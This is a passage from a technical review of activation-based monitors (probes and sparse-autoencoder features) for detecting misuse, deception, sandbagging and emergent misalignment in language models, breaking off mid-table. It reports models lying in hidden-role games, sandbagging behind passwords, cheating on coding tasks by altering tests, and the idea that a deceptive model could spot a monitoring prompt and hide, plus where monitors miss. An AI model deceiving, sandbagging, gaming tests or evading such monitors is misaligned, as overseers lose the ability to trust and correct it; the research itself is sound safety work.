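Maxima also catch evidence that averaging misses because it appears in only a few tokens. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of detecting false statements by language models, maxima of learned features beat averages in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. *AbsTopK* (2025), however, found averages of SAE features slightly better on 35 tasks such as identifying a text's language or topic. Those properties usually run through a whole text, so averaging loses little and reduces noise. But a harmful request may take up only one sentence of a long conversation, which favours maxima.

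Pooling over a whole text also accumulates accidental activations. A feature that fires by mistake on one token in 10,000 will fire somewhere in a 1,000-token text about 10% of the time. A developer who sets the threshold on short prompts should therefore expect more false alarms on long ones. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's study reports recall at a fixed false-positive rate, so neither shows how much this matters in practice.

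### Against pooled dense probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested whether the gain from pooling belonged to SAEs or would appear for any method that reads the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues max-pooled 128 SAE features on a random sample of their classification tasks. As a dense competitor they trained an attention probe, which has two learned directions, $q$ and $v$:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{\,q \cdot x_s}}$$

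Here $v$ scores each token's activation $x_t$, and $q$ sets how much that token counts. The probe can put nearly all the weight on one sentence or spread it over the text. Like the method in the last row of the table, it scores each activation before combining tokens, so the individual numbers in the activation don't have to be meaningful.

When SAE probes and baselines both read only the last token, the SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks. Max-pooling the SAE features raised this to 19.6%, but adding attention probes to the baselines cut it to 8.7%. The exact rates are uncertain because the study reports a sample of 60 tasks but lists detailed results for 46, and the percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. Still, the drop from nine wins to four supports the suspicion that weak baselines had made the SAE probes look better than they were.

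The margins are often small. The next table gives AUROCs for four of the tasks, taking the best of the pooled SAE probes in each case:

| Task | Dense probe, last token | Pooled SAE features | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Happiness in tweets | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 0.926 | 0.909 | 0.931 |

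For hate speech, the task closest to moderation, reading the whole text helped both methods a great deal. Most of the difference between the first two columns came from the extra tokens, so those columns alone don't show that the SAE found something the dense probe could not.

Kantamneni and colleagues think this may explain Anthropic's result, since its pooled baseline took the maximum of each number in the activation across the text, but they could not check without access to Anthropic's data. Their objection also applies to OpenAI's study, which compared SAE features with last-token, max-pooled and averaged activations but not with an attention probe. Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes when computation during monitoring is limited, but an attention probe would need very little computation at that stage.

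Gallifant and colleagues' favourable results on jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxicity have the same weakness. They summed each feature's strength over the text, recorded only whether the total exceeded 1, and gave the classifier every feature in the SAE, but their dense baseline used a single token. When Kantamneni and colleagues applied the same threshold to their max-pooled features, the results got worse.

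The gap between a last-token baseline and pooling over the whole text depends on the task. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) used probes on a model's written reasoning to predict whether its final response would be harmful. Max-pooling over the reasoning gave an average AUROC of 0.925, mean-pooling gave 0.913, and using only the last token gave 0.720. On a task like this, almost any method that reads the whole text would look much better than a last-token probe.

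### Prompted probing

Pooling combines evidence from many tokens after the model has processed them, while prompted probing has the model combine it during processing. Tillman and Mossing added a question to the end of each passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a dense linear probe on the activation at the last token after the question. The model has to bring the relevant information together at that token to predict an answer.

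This was generally the best method when labels were scarce, and with more data it was about as good as pooled SAE features. It matched or beat the ordinary last-token probe in all four transfer comparisons. Combining SAE features with the question did not substantially improve results on harassment, which fits Tillman and Mossing's view that both methods collect the same evidence from earlier tokens.

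David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, examined which part of the added text matters. They work at Zenity, a security company. They tested three open models on 13 benchmarks of jailbreaks, malicious instructions and ordinary chat, each time leaving the benchmark under test out of the training data. The table shows how the added text changed AUROC, in hundredths, averaged over the nine benchmarks that contained malicious prompts:

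| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| Classify the message as A or B | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 | +0.6 |

On Llama and Gemma, asking for a classification helped about as much with the meaningless labels A and B as with the real class names, but the real names improved recall at a 1% false-positive rate, which matters more for a monitor. The gains were largest where the probe had been weakest. On HarmBench, for example, the Llama probe's AUROC rose from about 0.81 to 0.91. Adding text also helped most of the pooled dense probes tested, including attention probes, so a developer can combine prompting with dense pooling.

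The method takes more compute than an ordinary probe because the model has to process the added text, but the model can reuse its stored computation for the conversation. David and Fomin's instruction was 29 tokens long. Tillman and Mossing see another risk: a deceptive model might recognise the monitoring question and hide what it would otherwise reveal. An ordinary probe doesn't alert the model in this way because it adds no text to the conversation.

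Developers now also use the model's own written judgment to detect misuse. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic describes adding a short instruction after each response so that Claude assesses the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, at a 1% false-positive rate. That figure measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't count harmful conversations that both missed.

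### Personal data at Rakuten

The best evidence for SAE features in a working product comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in SAEs looking useful. It built a detector of personal information to filter messages to Rakuten's AI agents. Rakuten is a Japanese technology company, and the detector had to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained it only on synthetic messages, then tested it on real ones.

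A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, processed each message, and a classifier used the 32,768 features of an SAE to label every token, without pooling into a single score for the message. On real messages, the SAE classifier had higher recall than classifiers on the original activations, and attention probes had recall between the two. Rakuten deployed the SAE version.

Part of the difference could come from the type of classifier. Goodfire used a random forest on the SAE features and XGBoost on the original activations. Both combine decision trees, and each split in a tree normally uses one number, so trees have the same difficulty with the original activations as max-pooling does. But this can't be the whole reason, because logistic regression and attention probes don't depend on single numbers. Logistic regression did worse than XGBoost on the original activations, and the attention probes lost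 more accuracy than the SAE classifier on real data.

The SAE itself may have helped with Japanese. Goodfire had trained it on both Japanese and English text, so it could learn features for Japanese names and addresses without labels. In separate tests on synthetic data, classifiers using SAE features beat classifiers using the original activations in Japanese and in mixed-language text, but not in English alone. Goodfire also suggests that its fairly small dictionary split concepts less than the larger dictionaries in earlier studies.

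SAE features had the advantage here after the move from synthetic to real messages, unlike in Anthropic's experiment, where the move from synthetic to human-written prompts favoured the original activations. Tyagi and Heimersheim provide some indirect support for Goodfire's result. When they added spam emails written by a language model to a few real ones, their SAE probes kept improving at ten or twenty times the original number, while performance across their best probes declined at those levels. However, they measured this on familiar kinds of email, and their results on text messages were less consistent.

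Personal information is also easier to detect than harmful intent. A phone number is recognisable from a few neighbouring tokens, while recognising a request for a dangerous procedure may require the whole conversation. At Rakuten, a smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task found as many items with exactly the right boundaries as the SAE probes did, and more when partial matches counted. Goodfire argues for probes because, once a model is already reading the messages, adding a detector for another category takes very little extra compute and leaves the existing ones unchanged. Dense probes also have this advantage.

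## Deception features that stayed silent in a hidden-role game

A lie can use the same words as a true statement, so reading a model's output may not be enough to catch one. Monitors that read activations might do better, and some SAE features have labels such as "deception and betrayal", so they seem usable without training a new detector. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such features fire when a model lies to win a game, and most did not. Deception may be spread over many features, but the study can't rule out several simpler explanations.

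### The game

The researchers based their game on Secret Hitler, a hidden-role party game. Three of the five players are Liberals, one is a Fascist and one is the Fascist Leader, whose side wins at once if the group elects the Leader president. The model receives a prewritten transcript of five rounds and part of a sixth, in which it is the Fascist Leader and the main candidate for president. Two players ask which side it is on, and one warns that silence will count as an admission. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them and the new president can pardon offenders. The model then writes its speech, which the researchers count as a lie if the model denies being on the Fascist side.

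All 38 models lied at least once. This is weak evidence of how often each one lies, because the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. Two lies in two trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 22%. Grok 3 lied in 2 of 10 trials. All six models that played a version about snails and slugs also lied at least once, so the political theme wasn't necessary for lying. In a version with teams called Truthers and Liars, Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted that it was a Liar.

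The prompt begins by telling the model to play ruthlessly to win, so DeLeeuw and colleagues don't claim that the lies were spontaneous. It is also debatable whether a bluff in a game counts as deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. If the model represents its speech as playing a part, a deception feature might not fire.

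### Which features fired

For Gemma 2, the researchers searched the labels of a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features for words such as "deception", "manipulation" and "falsehood". They found a feature for deception and betrayal, another for deception and manipulation, one for falsehoods in political speech, and one for misinformation in news. All four were inactive in most of the lies, and only a feature for secrecy fired reliably.

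The secrecy feature would probably make a poor monitor, because it may respond to the secret loyalties and hidden roles in the prompt, which players with nothing to hide also read. DeLeeuw and colleagues report no honest speeches for comparison, so the feature's false-positive rate is unknown. They also don't report how many transcripts they examined or how often each feature fired. If a feature stayed at zero on ten lies in a row, it could still fire on as many as 26% of lies.

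The deception features were also mostly inactive on published transcripts of a simulated stockbroker concealing insider trading. But GPT-4 generated those lies, and Gemma only processed the text. This could test whether Gemma's features activate on another model's deception, but not whether they activate when Gemma itself generates lies.

### What the labels leave out

Language models write most feature labels, and *DECODE* (2026) notes that these models are prone to producing explanations that don't match the feature. Even a label that passes the usual checks may be a poor guide to what a feature will catch. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* shows eight features whose labels scored above 0.9 but which didn't fire on new texts written to match them. Three of the eight may have failed to fire because the new texts began with the words that should have activated the feature.

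Automatic labelling is particularly unreliable for lies. The language model that writes the labels can recognize a passage about betrayal, but it usually can't tell from the text whether the writer is lying. Features that respond to discussion of deception are therefore likely to get "deception" labels, while a feature that tracks the studied model's own lies might get a label about something else.

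Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, found signs of this in another hidden-role game, in which impostors kill crewmates and try to avoid suspicion. They took factual questions with ready-made answers, added an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest, and picked SAE features that differed most between the two versions. They then tested whether these features could tell impostors from crewmates. The table shows five of the ten they report:

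| Automatic label, shortened | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation or fraud | 0.675 |
| The assistant is open about its limitations | 0.500 |
| Contexts involving deception or lying | 0.182 |

The feature for contexts involving deception tended to rank crewmates above impostors. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it responds to people analysing deception, which crewmates have to do to find the impostors. Four of the ten features scored exactly 0.500, as a feature would if it never fired. Testing only those four might have led someone to conclude that single features can't detect deception, although two others did well. The best feature's label is about honesty, so a search for "deception" would have missed it.

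These scores may overstate how well the features detect deception. The game's instructions give each player a role, and the researchers acknowledge that their methods might be detecting the role instead. Impostors also sometimes tell the truth. Even at face value, an AUROC of 0.967 corresponds to a recall of about 61% at a 1% false-positive rate, and 0.851 to only 20%, if the methods' outputs for the two classes follow bell curves of equal width.

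### Steering and detecting

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by steering it, which means raising or lowering the strength of a feature while the model writes. In the snails-and-slugs version, they tried more than 100 features from Goodfire's SAE, most of them related to deception. The model still lied when the feature for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was at its minimum and when it was at its maximum, although the same steering tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

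There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented lying but severely damaged the model's coherence. Maximising a feature for articles and linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions that resembled public apologies. A feature for people falling for trickery could make the model lie on prompts that didn't otherwise lead to lies.

Steering one feature at a time would fail if deception were spread over many features, but it would also fail if the features were mislabeled or if they indicated lying without causing it. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso steered Llama 3.3 70B with their best features, which separated impostors from crewmates, but couldn't make it lie less. Small changes had no effect, and large ones made the model hallucinate.

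Steering can also work where detection is poor. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B incentives to deceive without telling it to. At the last token of the prompt, a linear probe could barely predict whether the response would be deceptive (AUROC 0.60). Yet directions computed at that token worked best for steering, and steering against one of them made 86% of the fabricated answers honest. Random directions did the same for 35%, so the occasional steering successes in Secret Agenda may have little to do with what the features represent.

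In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) repeatedly removed deception-related features from DistilGPT-2 and found that deception returned. But the model has only 82 million parameters, and Kapelko retrained it on false statements after each removal. Kapelko also didn't test whether removing random features had the same effect.

### Insider trading without labels

DeLeeuw and colleagues got more promising results when they chose features without using labels. They wrote 149 prompts that tempted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to trade on inside information, then sorted its responses into completed trades, trades it identified but didn't make, and refusals. When they plotted the SAE activations in two dimensions, trades and refusals formed separate clusters. They think this suggests that looking at many unlabelled features together could help assess risk.

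The features that differed most between trades and refusals concerned quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. A response that places an order contains quantities and order code, so a simple text search might separate the two groups just as well. The comparison also doesn't test for lying, since a model can trade illegally without saying anything false. The researchers also used the same responses to select the features and to show the difference. With about 65,000 features, chance would produce around 65 differences significant at the 0.001 level.

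### Features that flip under instruction

Single features looked much more reliable in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked models to judge whether factual statements were true. They told the model in one prompt that it was honest and must judge correctly, and in another that it was dishonest and must judge incorrectly. A third, neutral prompt mentioned neither. They recorded SAE features at the last token before the answer and looked for those whose average strength changed most between prompts.

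In Llama 3.1 8B, a few features switched almost completely between the honest and dishonest prompts. One at layer 16 was active almost only under the honest prompt, and one at layer 32 mainly under the dishonest one. The pattern held on a varied set of everyday claims, where plotting the original activations along their directions of greatest variance didn't separate true statements from false ones.

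However, the two prompts differ in their wording as well as in the answers they produce. A feature could flip because the prompt contains the word "dishonest", whether or not the model then lies. The published accuracy figures suggest a way to check. On the everyday claims, Llama answered correctly 76.3% of the time under the neutral prompt and 29.7% under the dishonest one. If the dishonest prompt made it reverse a share $f$ of its answers, regardless of whether they were right, then

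$$0.763(1-f) + 0.237f = 0.297$$

which gives $f \approx 0.89$. So in about one case in nine, the model apparently gave its usual answer despite the instruction. If the features flipped in those cases too, they were tracking the instruction. Long and colleagues don't report this comparison, and they didn't test whether changing the features would change the answers.

Features found using instructed deception may also miss spontaneous deception. Luikham compared the average directions for the two and found a cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions and chance would give about 0.01. Trained probes can have the same problem. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector that was almost perfect on instructed deception but barely detected spontaneous deception.

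### An experiment that would separate the explanations

DeLeeuw and colleagues leave open whether the labels are wrong or deception is distributed. A better-controlled version of their game could help decide. The transcript would stay the same except for the model's role, and the researchers would supply the speech so that each role makes each claim equally often:

| Role | Says it is a Liberal | Says it is a Fascist |
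|---|---|---|
| Liberal | honest | lie |
| Fascist Leader | lie | honest |

A feature that tracks only the role, or only the claim, would have an AUROC of 0.5 for lying. The words of a speech would be the same whether it was honest or a lie. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control with two models that both deny having a hidden goal that only one of them has. A trained probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

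The researchers would then compare several monitors on the tokens of the speech. They would choose features and train probes on some games, then test both on other games with different team names.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Features with deception labels fail, but another single feature works | The labels misled the search |
| Every single feature fails, but a weighted sum of many works | The evidence is spread over the SAE's features |
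| Sums of features fail, but a dense linear probe works | The SAE lost the signal |
| Linear probes fail, but a nonlinear probe works | The evidence lies in combinations of directions |
| Everything fails | The model may not represent the speech as a lie at that layer |

Secret Agenda tested only features chosen by their labels, so its results are compatible with every row. It did not include a dense probe, which could have shown whether Gemma's activations contained a usable signal. It seems less likely that the SAE lost the signal completely, because *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that classifiers on many SAE features detected lies roughly as well as classifiers on the original activations. Even if detecting deception required a weighted sum of features, that would show only that this SAE spreads the evidence out. Another SAE for the same model might gather it into one feature, as fine-tuning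 on conversations partly did for harmful intent.

### Models that hide their abilities

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) could examine the same model with its deceptive behaviour switched on or off, a control that Secret Agenda lacked. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during testing. One team trained some models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and another team tried to identify them. After the game, knowing which models were sandbagging, the researchers applied Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to Cedar and Oak, the two sandbagging models fine-tuned from that model.

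Some of the strongest features looked suspicious even on harmless everyday prompts. In Cedar, a feature for explaining a programming error was among the ten strongest on all 100 prompts, and one for careful hedging was on 68. In Oak, a feature for rejecting the user's request was among the ten strongest on 60. But a feature for Indonesian and Malay grammar was also in Cedar's top ten on 81 prompts, so an unusually strong feature may reflect some other effect of fine-tuning.

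A feature labelled as the assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information seemed to fit sandbagging better. In Cedar, it was higher on the tests than with the password or in the original Llama, but only after the researchers had shifted each model's scores so that their medians on everyday prompts matched. Suppose the feature averages 2.0 on everyday prompts and 2.2 on tests in the original model, and 1.0 and 2.1 in Cedar. Cedar is lower in both settings, but after the shift it scores higher on the tests, because its test score is 1.1 above the everyday level, compared with 0.2 for the original. The shift makes sense if fine-tuning lowered the feature everywhere, but the apparent rise is misleading if fine-tuning lowered it only on everyday prompts.

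The feature was also not among Cedar's strongest, and its strength was only weakly related to how much Cedar underperformed on each test. The password made no significant difference in Oak. Cedar may not represent itself as hiding anything, since its training taught it to imitate a weaker model. If so, a monitor for deception would have little to detect, however many features it used.

False alarms were also a risk. The original Llama was not sandbagging on the tests and never explicitly refused. Yet its strongest feature was one for explaining why it can't fulfil an unethical request, which an auditor could have mistaken for sandbagging. The researchers didn't analyse SAE features in the game's honest models, so they couldn't measure how often such mistakes would occur.

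Taylor and colleagues are largely divided on whether SAEs would have helped during the game. Without the original Llama or the passwords, the auditors could not have made the most informative comparisons. A developer auditing its own model usually has the version from before fine-tuning and can look for features that changed. OpenAI researchers found a "toxic persona" feature in misaligned models this way.

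## A single feature that did detect misaligned models

The best evidence for single features comes from OpenAI's toxic persona feature. The increase in its activation separated misaligned versions of GPT-4o from well-behaved ones without error. This task was easier than the one in the hidden-role game, because the feature only had to show whether a whole model had changed. The deception features in the game had to activate on a particular lie, and most of them did not.

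### Emergent misalignment

Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a small, specialised dataset. If the answers in that dataset are bad in one narrow way, the model can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in models fine-tuned on insecure code and called it emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model's first three ideas were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

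Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 26 datasets. For each of eight subjects, such as health and law, they used separate datasets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. The other two datasets contained secure and insecure code. They gave each model 44 open-ended prompts and measured how often its answers showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. All 17 datasets of wrong answers or insecure code produced misalignment, and the nine datasets of correct answers or secure code did not.

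### Comparing features before and after training

To find out what had changed inside the models, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the version of GPT-4o that existed before any chat training. They averaged each feature's strength over all the tokens of the evaluation conversations, once for the original model and once for the fine-tuned one, and subtracted:

$$\Delta_j = \bar{z}_j^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{z}_j^{\,\text{before}}$$

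The researchers ranked the features by their average increase in activation in nine misaligned models and steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. The feature ranked tenth had the strongest effect. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. In ordinary text, the feature activates most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, so they named it "toxic persona".

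The increase in this feature separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones perfectly. Wang and colleagues don't state how many models they compared, but one per dataset would make 26. They had also used nine of the misaligned models to find the feature, so this was not a test on unseen models. With 17 misaligned and 9 aligned models, an irrelevant feature would have about a 1 in 3.1 million chance of separating them perfectly, so a search through 2.1 million independent features would have roughly even odds of finding one that did so by luck. But this feature also had the strongest effect on behaviour, and there would be no reason to expect that of a feature that separated the models by luck, so luck is a poor explanation.

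A more serious possibility is that the feature tracks wrong answers in the training data, which always came with misalignment in these datasets. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed answers and vulnerable code written by people, and the feature was not very active in those models. The models also showed almost no misalignment, provided training stopped before they became incoherent. So wrong training answers alone don't make the feature more active. With more training, some of these models did give harmful answers among the garbled ones. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect from emergent misalignment, but an alarm on the toxic persona feature would probably have missed it.

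### Rises that behavioural tests did not show

The feature's activation also rose in some models that scored 0% on the misalignment test. When the researchers mixed good and bad answers in datasets of 6,000 examples, the activation increased substantially with only 5% bad data, for both code and health advice. Misaligned behaviour appeared at 25% bad data for health and 75% for code.

Each of these mixtures produced a separate model, so the result shows that the feature is sensitive to small amounts of bad data, but not that it rises before bad behaviour within one training run. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured timing in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, using a monitor that reads seven directions in four smaller open models. In the 24 runs that ended in misalignment, the monitor raised its alarm before the behavioural test in four runs,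 at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four.

Whether the alarm at 5% was correct depends on what the model would do on other prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models trained on mixtures of good and bad data can show 0% misalignment on standard tests but misbehave when a prompt contains cues from the bad examples. The models with 5% bad data may have had this hidden problem, or the feature's activation may have risen without affecting their behavior. Someone could check by testing those models on prompts that resemble their training data.

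A clearer success came from a version of GPT-4o trained on 6,000 examples of cheating on coding tasks, for instance by altering the tests that check the code. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model trained on honest solutions. More specific tests showed that the cheating model more often removed safety checks, made up facts about events after its training and answered questions that required tools it didn't have. The feature rose less than in the broadly misaligned models, so a threshold set to catch only those might have missed this model.

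### Why this task suits one feature

A monitor that compares whole models can average over many messages. Suppose, as an invented example, that a feature's strength varies between messages with a standard deviation of 1, and fine-tuning raises its mean by 0.3. That increase is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in a single message. Averaging over $n$ independent messages divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$, so with 44 messages it falls to about 0.15, and the increase of 0.3 is then about two standard deviations.

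Having the original model helps further, because both models can process the same prompts. Much of the variation comes from the prompts themselves and cancels when the developer subtracts one model's scores from the other's. If the two models' scores on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference on one prompt is $\sqrt{2(1-0.9)} \approx 0.45$. For bell curves of equal width, the results are:

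| Score | Gap in standard deviations | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength on one message | 0.3 | 0.58 | 2% |
| Average over 44 messages | 2.0 | 0.92 | 37% |
| Average change on the same 44 prompts | 4.4 | 0.999 | 98% |

The feature is therefore excellent for comparing models but almost useless as an alarm on single messages. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the original model's messages, it would flag about 1,000 of 100,000 messages from that model and 2,100 of 100,000 from the misaligned one. The increase would make it obvious that the model had changed, but about half of the 2,100 flags would have occurred without the misalignment. The flags also wouldn't show which answers were harmful, since a misaligned model still gives many harmless ones.

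The real signal was stronger than in this example. Wang and colleagues could accurately classify a model as aligned or misaligned from the feature's average strength on any single evaluation prompt. But every model received the same prompt, so the threshold could be set for that prompt. An alarm on ordinary traffic has to use one threshold for jokes, medical questions and crime novels.

Averaging works here because the change is broad. If fine-tuning raised the feature on only one message in a thousand, averaging would dilute the signal a thousandfold, and a maximum might work better. Averaging also can't remove an increase caused by harmless fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In two of their four models, training on the harmless answers shifted the activations about two-thirds as far as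 training on the dangerous ones. According to *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026), to set the threshold, an auditor needs models known to be clean and models known to be misaligned.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had prompts that elicited it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature came 58th. An auditor who didn't know about the misbehaviour would have had to recognise that feature among dozens of others.

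### The same feature on single messages

The toxic persona feature can work on single messages when the message itself describes a toxic persona, as in jailbreaks that tell the model to become a character without morals. Wang and colleagues used the feature's peak strength to distinguish these jailbreaks from ordinary instructions, with an AUROC of 0.96. Under the bell-curve assumption, that AUROC corresponds to a recall of about 56% at a 1% false-positive rate.

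The feature distinguished persona jailbreaks from other kinds with an AUROC of 0.93, so it was usually much weaker on the other kinds. A developer who set the threshold for persona jailbreaks would therefore miss many requests disguised as historical research or fiction. The "toxic persona" label describes the feature well, but people can also get harmful help from a model in other ways.

### The other persona features

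Ten features passed the researchers' steering test. Several concern sarcasm, including sarcastic advice, satire and sarcasm in fiction. The others include understatement, scathing reviews and descriptions of what not to do. The ten directions are more similar to one another than those of random features, but the features are not copies of one another.

Different training data raised different features in this group. Obviously wrong advice raised the features for satire and sarcasm in fiction, while subtly wrong advice raised the one for understatement. Steering GPT-4o with toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, whereas steering with the satire feature could produce errors. A feature for one character deceiving another, found in the model that cheated on coding tasks, was among the best at making GPT-4o claim answers it couldn't have, an effect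 toxic persona did not have.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an "assistant persona" feature whose activation decreased more than any other feature's in misaligned models. Restoring it brought their misalignment scores below 1%. A monitor could also use such a feature by giving it a negative weight.

The choice of search method also affects which feature looks most important. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) compared good and bad answers from a single misaligned model and estimated how much each feature contributed to the bad ones. The top-ranked feature was for provocative, extreme rhetoric, and it also had the strongest steering effect of all the features they tested. They point out that the features that change most during fine-tuning need not be the ones that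 cause the misbehaviour.

### Four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for persona features in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, which made 17–35% of its answers to general questions misaligned. They compared each fine-tuned model with a version fine-tuned on good answers about the same subject, so features that only respond to medicine or law should largely cancel out.

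In all four models, features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay rose together, while features for refusal, empathetic language and the assistant's identity fell. Most of the 200 features that rose most had no obvious connection to misalignment, so the researchers used the features' labels to pick 25 to 39 promising ones per model and steered with them. Between four and nine of these features per model could make a well-behaved version of the model misaligned.

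The table shows how six of these features ranked among those that rose, where 1 is the largest increase. The last column gives the highest misalignment rate that steering with each feature produced while the model stayed coherent.

| Model and feature | Legal | Medical | Security | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, sarcastic praise | 4 | 4 | 5 | 10% |
| Gemma 2, megalomaniacal declarations | 174 | 74 | 330 | 36% |
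| Gemma 3, harmful jailbreak persona | 87 | 120 | 92 | 62% |
| Gemma 3, lethal force advocacy | 200 | 4,063 | fell | 13% |
| Llama, abusive control language | 5 | 3 | 43 | 21% |
| Qwen, "AIM" jailbreak persona | 16 | 27 | 8 | 10% |

Gemma 3's jailbreak persona feature closely resembles the toxic persona feature and had by far the strongest steering effect, but dozens of other features rose more. In Gemma 2, the sarcastic praise feature had a modest steering effect but was among those that rose most for every subject, so it might work better as a monitor than features that steer behaviour more strongly. The lethal force feature would be a poor choice because it rose with legal data and fell with security data.

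Vetter and colleagues tested steering, not detection, so these ranks are only a hint. A feature can rise a lot on average and still fail to separate misaligned models from others if harmless fine-tuning sometimes raises it as much. Vetter and colleagues also used one random seed per experiment.

### One feature or a family

The evidence suggests that emergent misalignment is caused by a family of features. Several can each produce misaligned behaviour, and which ones become more active depends on the model and the training data. A monitor can still detect misalignment from one feature if these features become more active together, because each then carries much the same information. This would not work if each feature represented a different part of the concept. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature became more active with every bad synthetic dataset, so it was enough for detection there even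 though it was not the only cause.

Relying on this one feature becomes riskier as misalignment takes more varied forms. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that two models with the same misalignment rate can misbehave in entirely different ways. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that some misaligned models describe themselves as misaligned, while others give harmful answers but identify as aligned AI systems. Neither finding involves SAE features, but both make it less likely that one persona feature would rise equally in every case.

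Nghiem and colleagues compared one direction with seven on 468 checkpoints from fine-tuning runs, with datasets not used to build the monitors. The single direction represented an "evil persona" and came from contrasting activations, without an SAE. The seven represented traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking.

| Monitor | Misaligned checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
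| Evil persona direction, linear model | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven directions, linear model | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Seven directions, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |

Seven directions were no better than one when combined with a linear model. Combining them with a random forest did improve results, because it can treat the same rise in one trait differently depending on the others. A developer who watches a family of features may therefore gain little from adding up their scores. The most useful directions also varied between models. When the researchers looked for the best three of the seven in each of the four models, no trait was in all four sets.

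## Four kinds of lie: dense, sparse and nonlinear probes compared

A model can lie by playing a part, keeping a secret, giving a wrong answer on purpose or pretending not to know something. If one deception feature misses most of these lies, a developer could give a classifier every feature in the SAE and let it learn how to weight them. Researchers at the University of Bonn tried this in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, using all 131,072 features of a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 27B. The same classifiers performed almost equally on the original activations, but neither version worked well enough to use as a monitor.

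### The test sets

The lies come from Liars' Bench, a public collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models. It counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie, which excludes honest mistakes. The Bonn team used four of its seven datasets:

| Test set | The lie |
|---|---|
| Convincing game | The model follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human |
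| Gender secret | A model fine-tuned to know the user's gender denies knowing it |
| Harm-pressure choice | In a harmful context, the model changes its answer to a multiple-choice question about biosecurity or cybersecurity |
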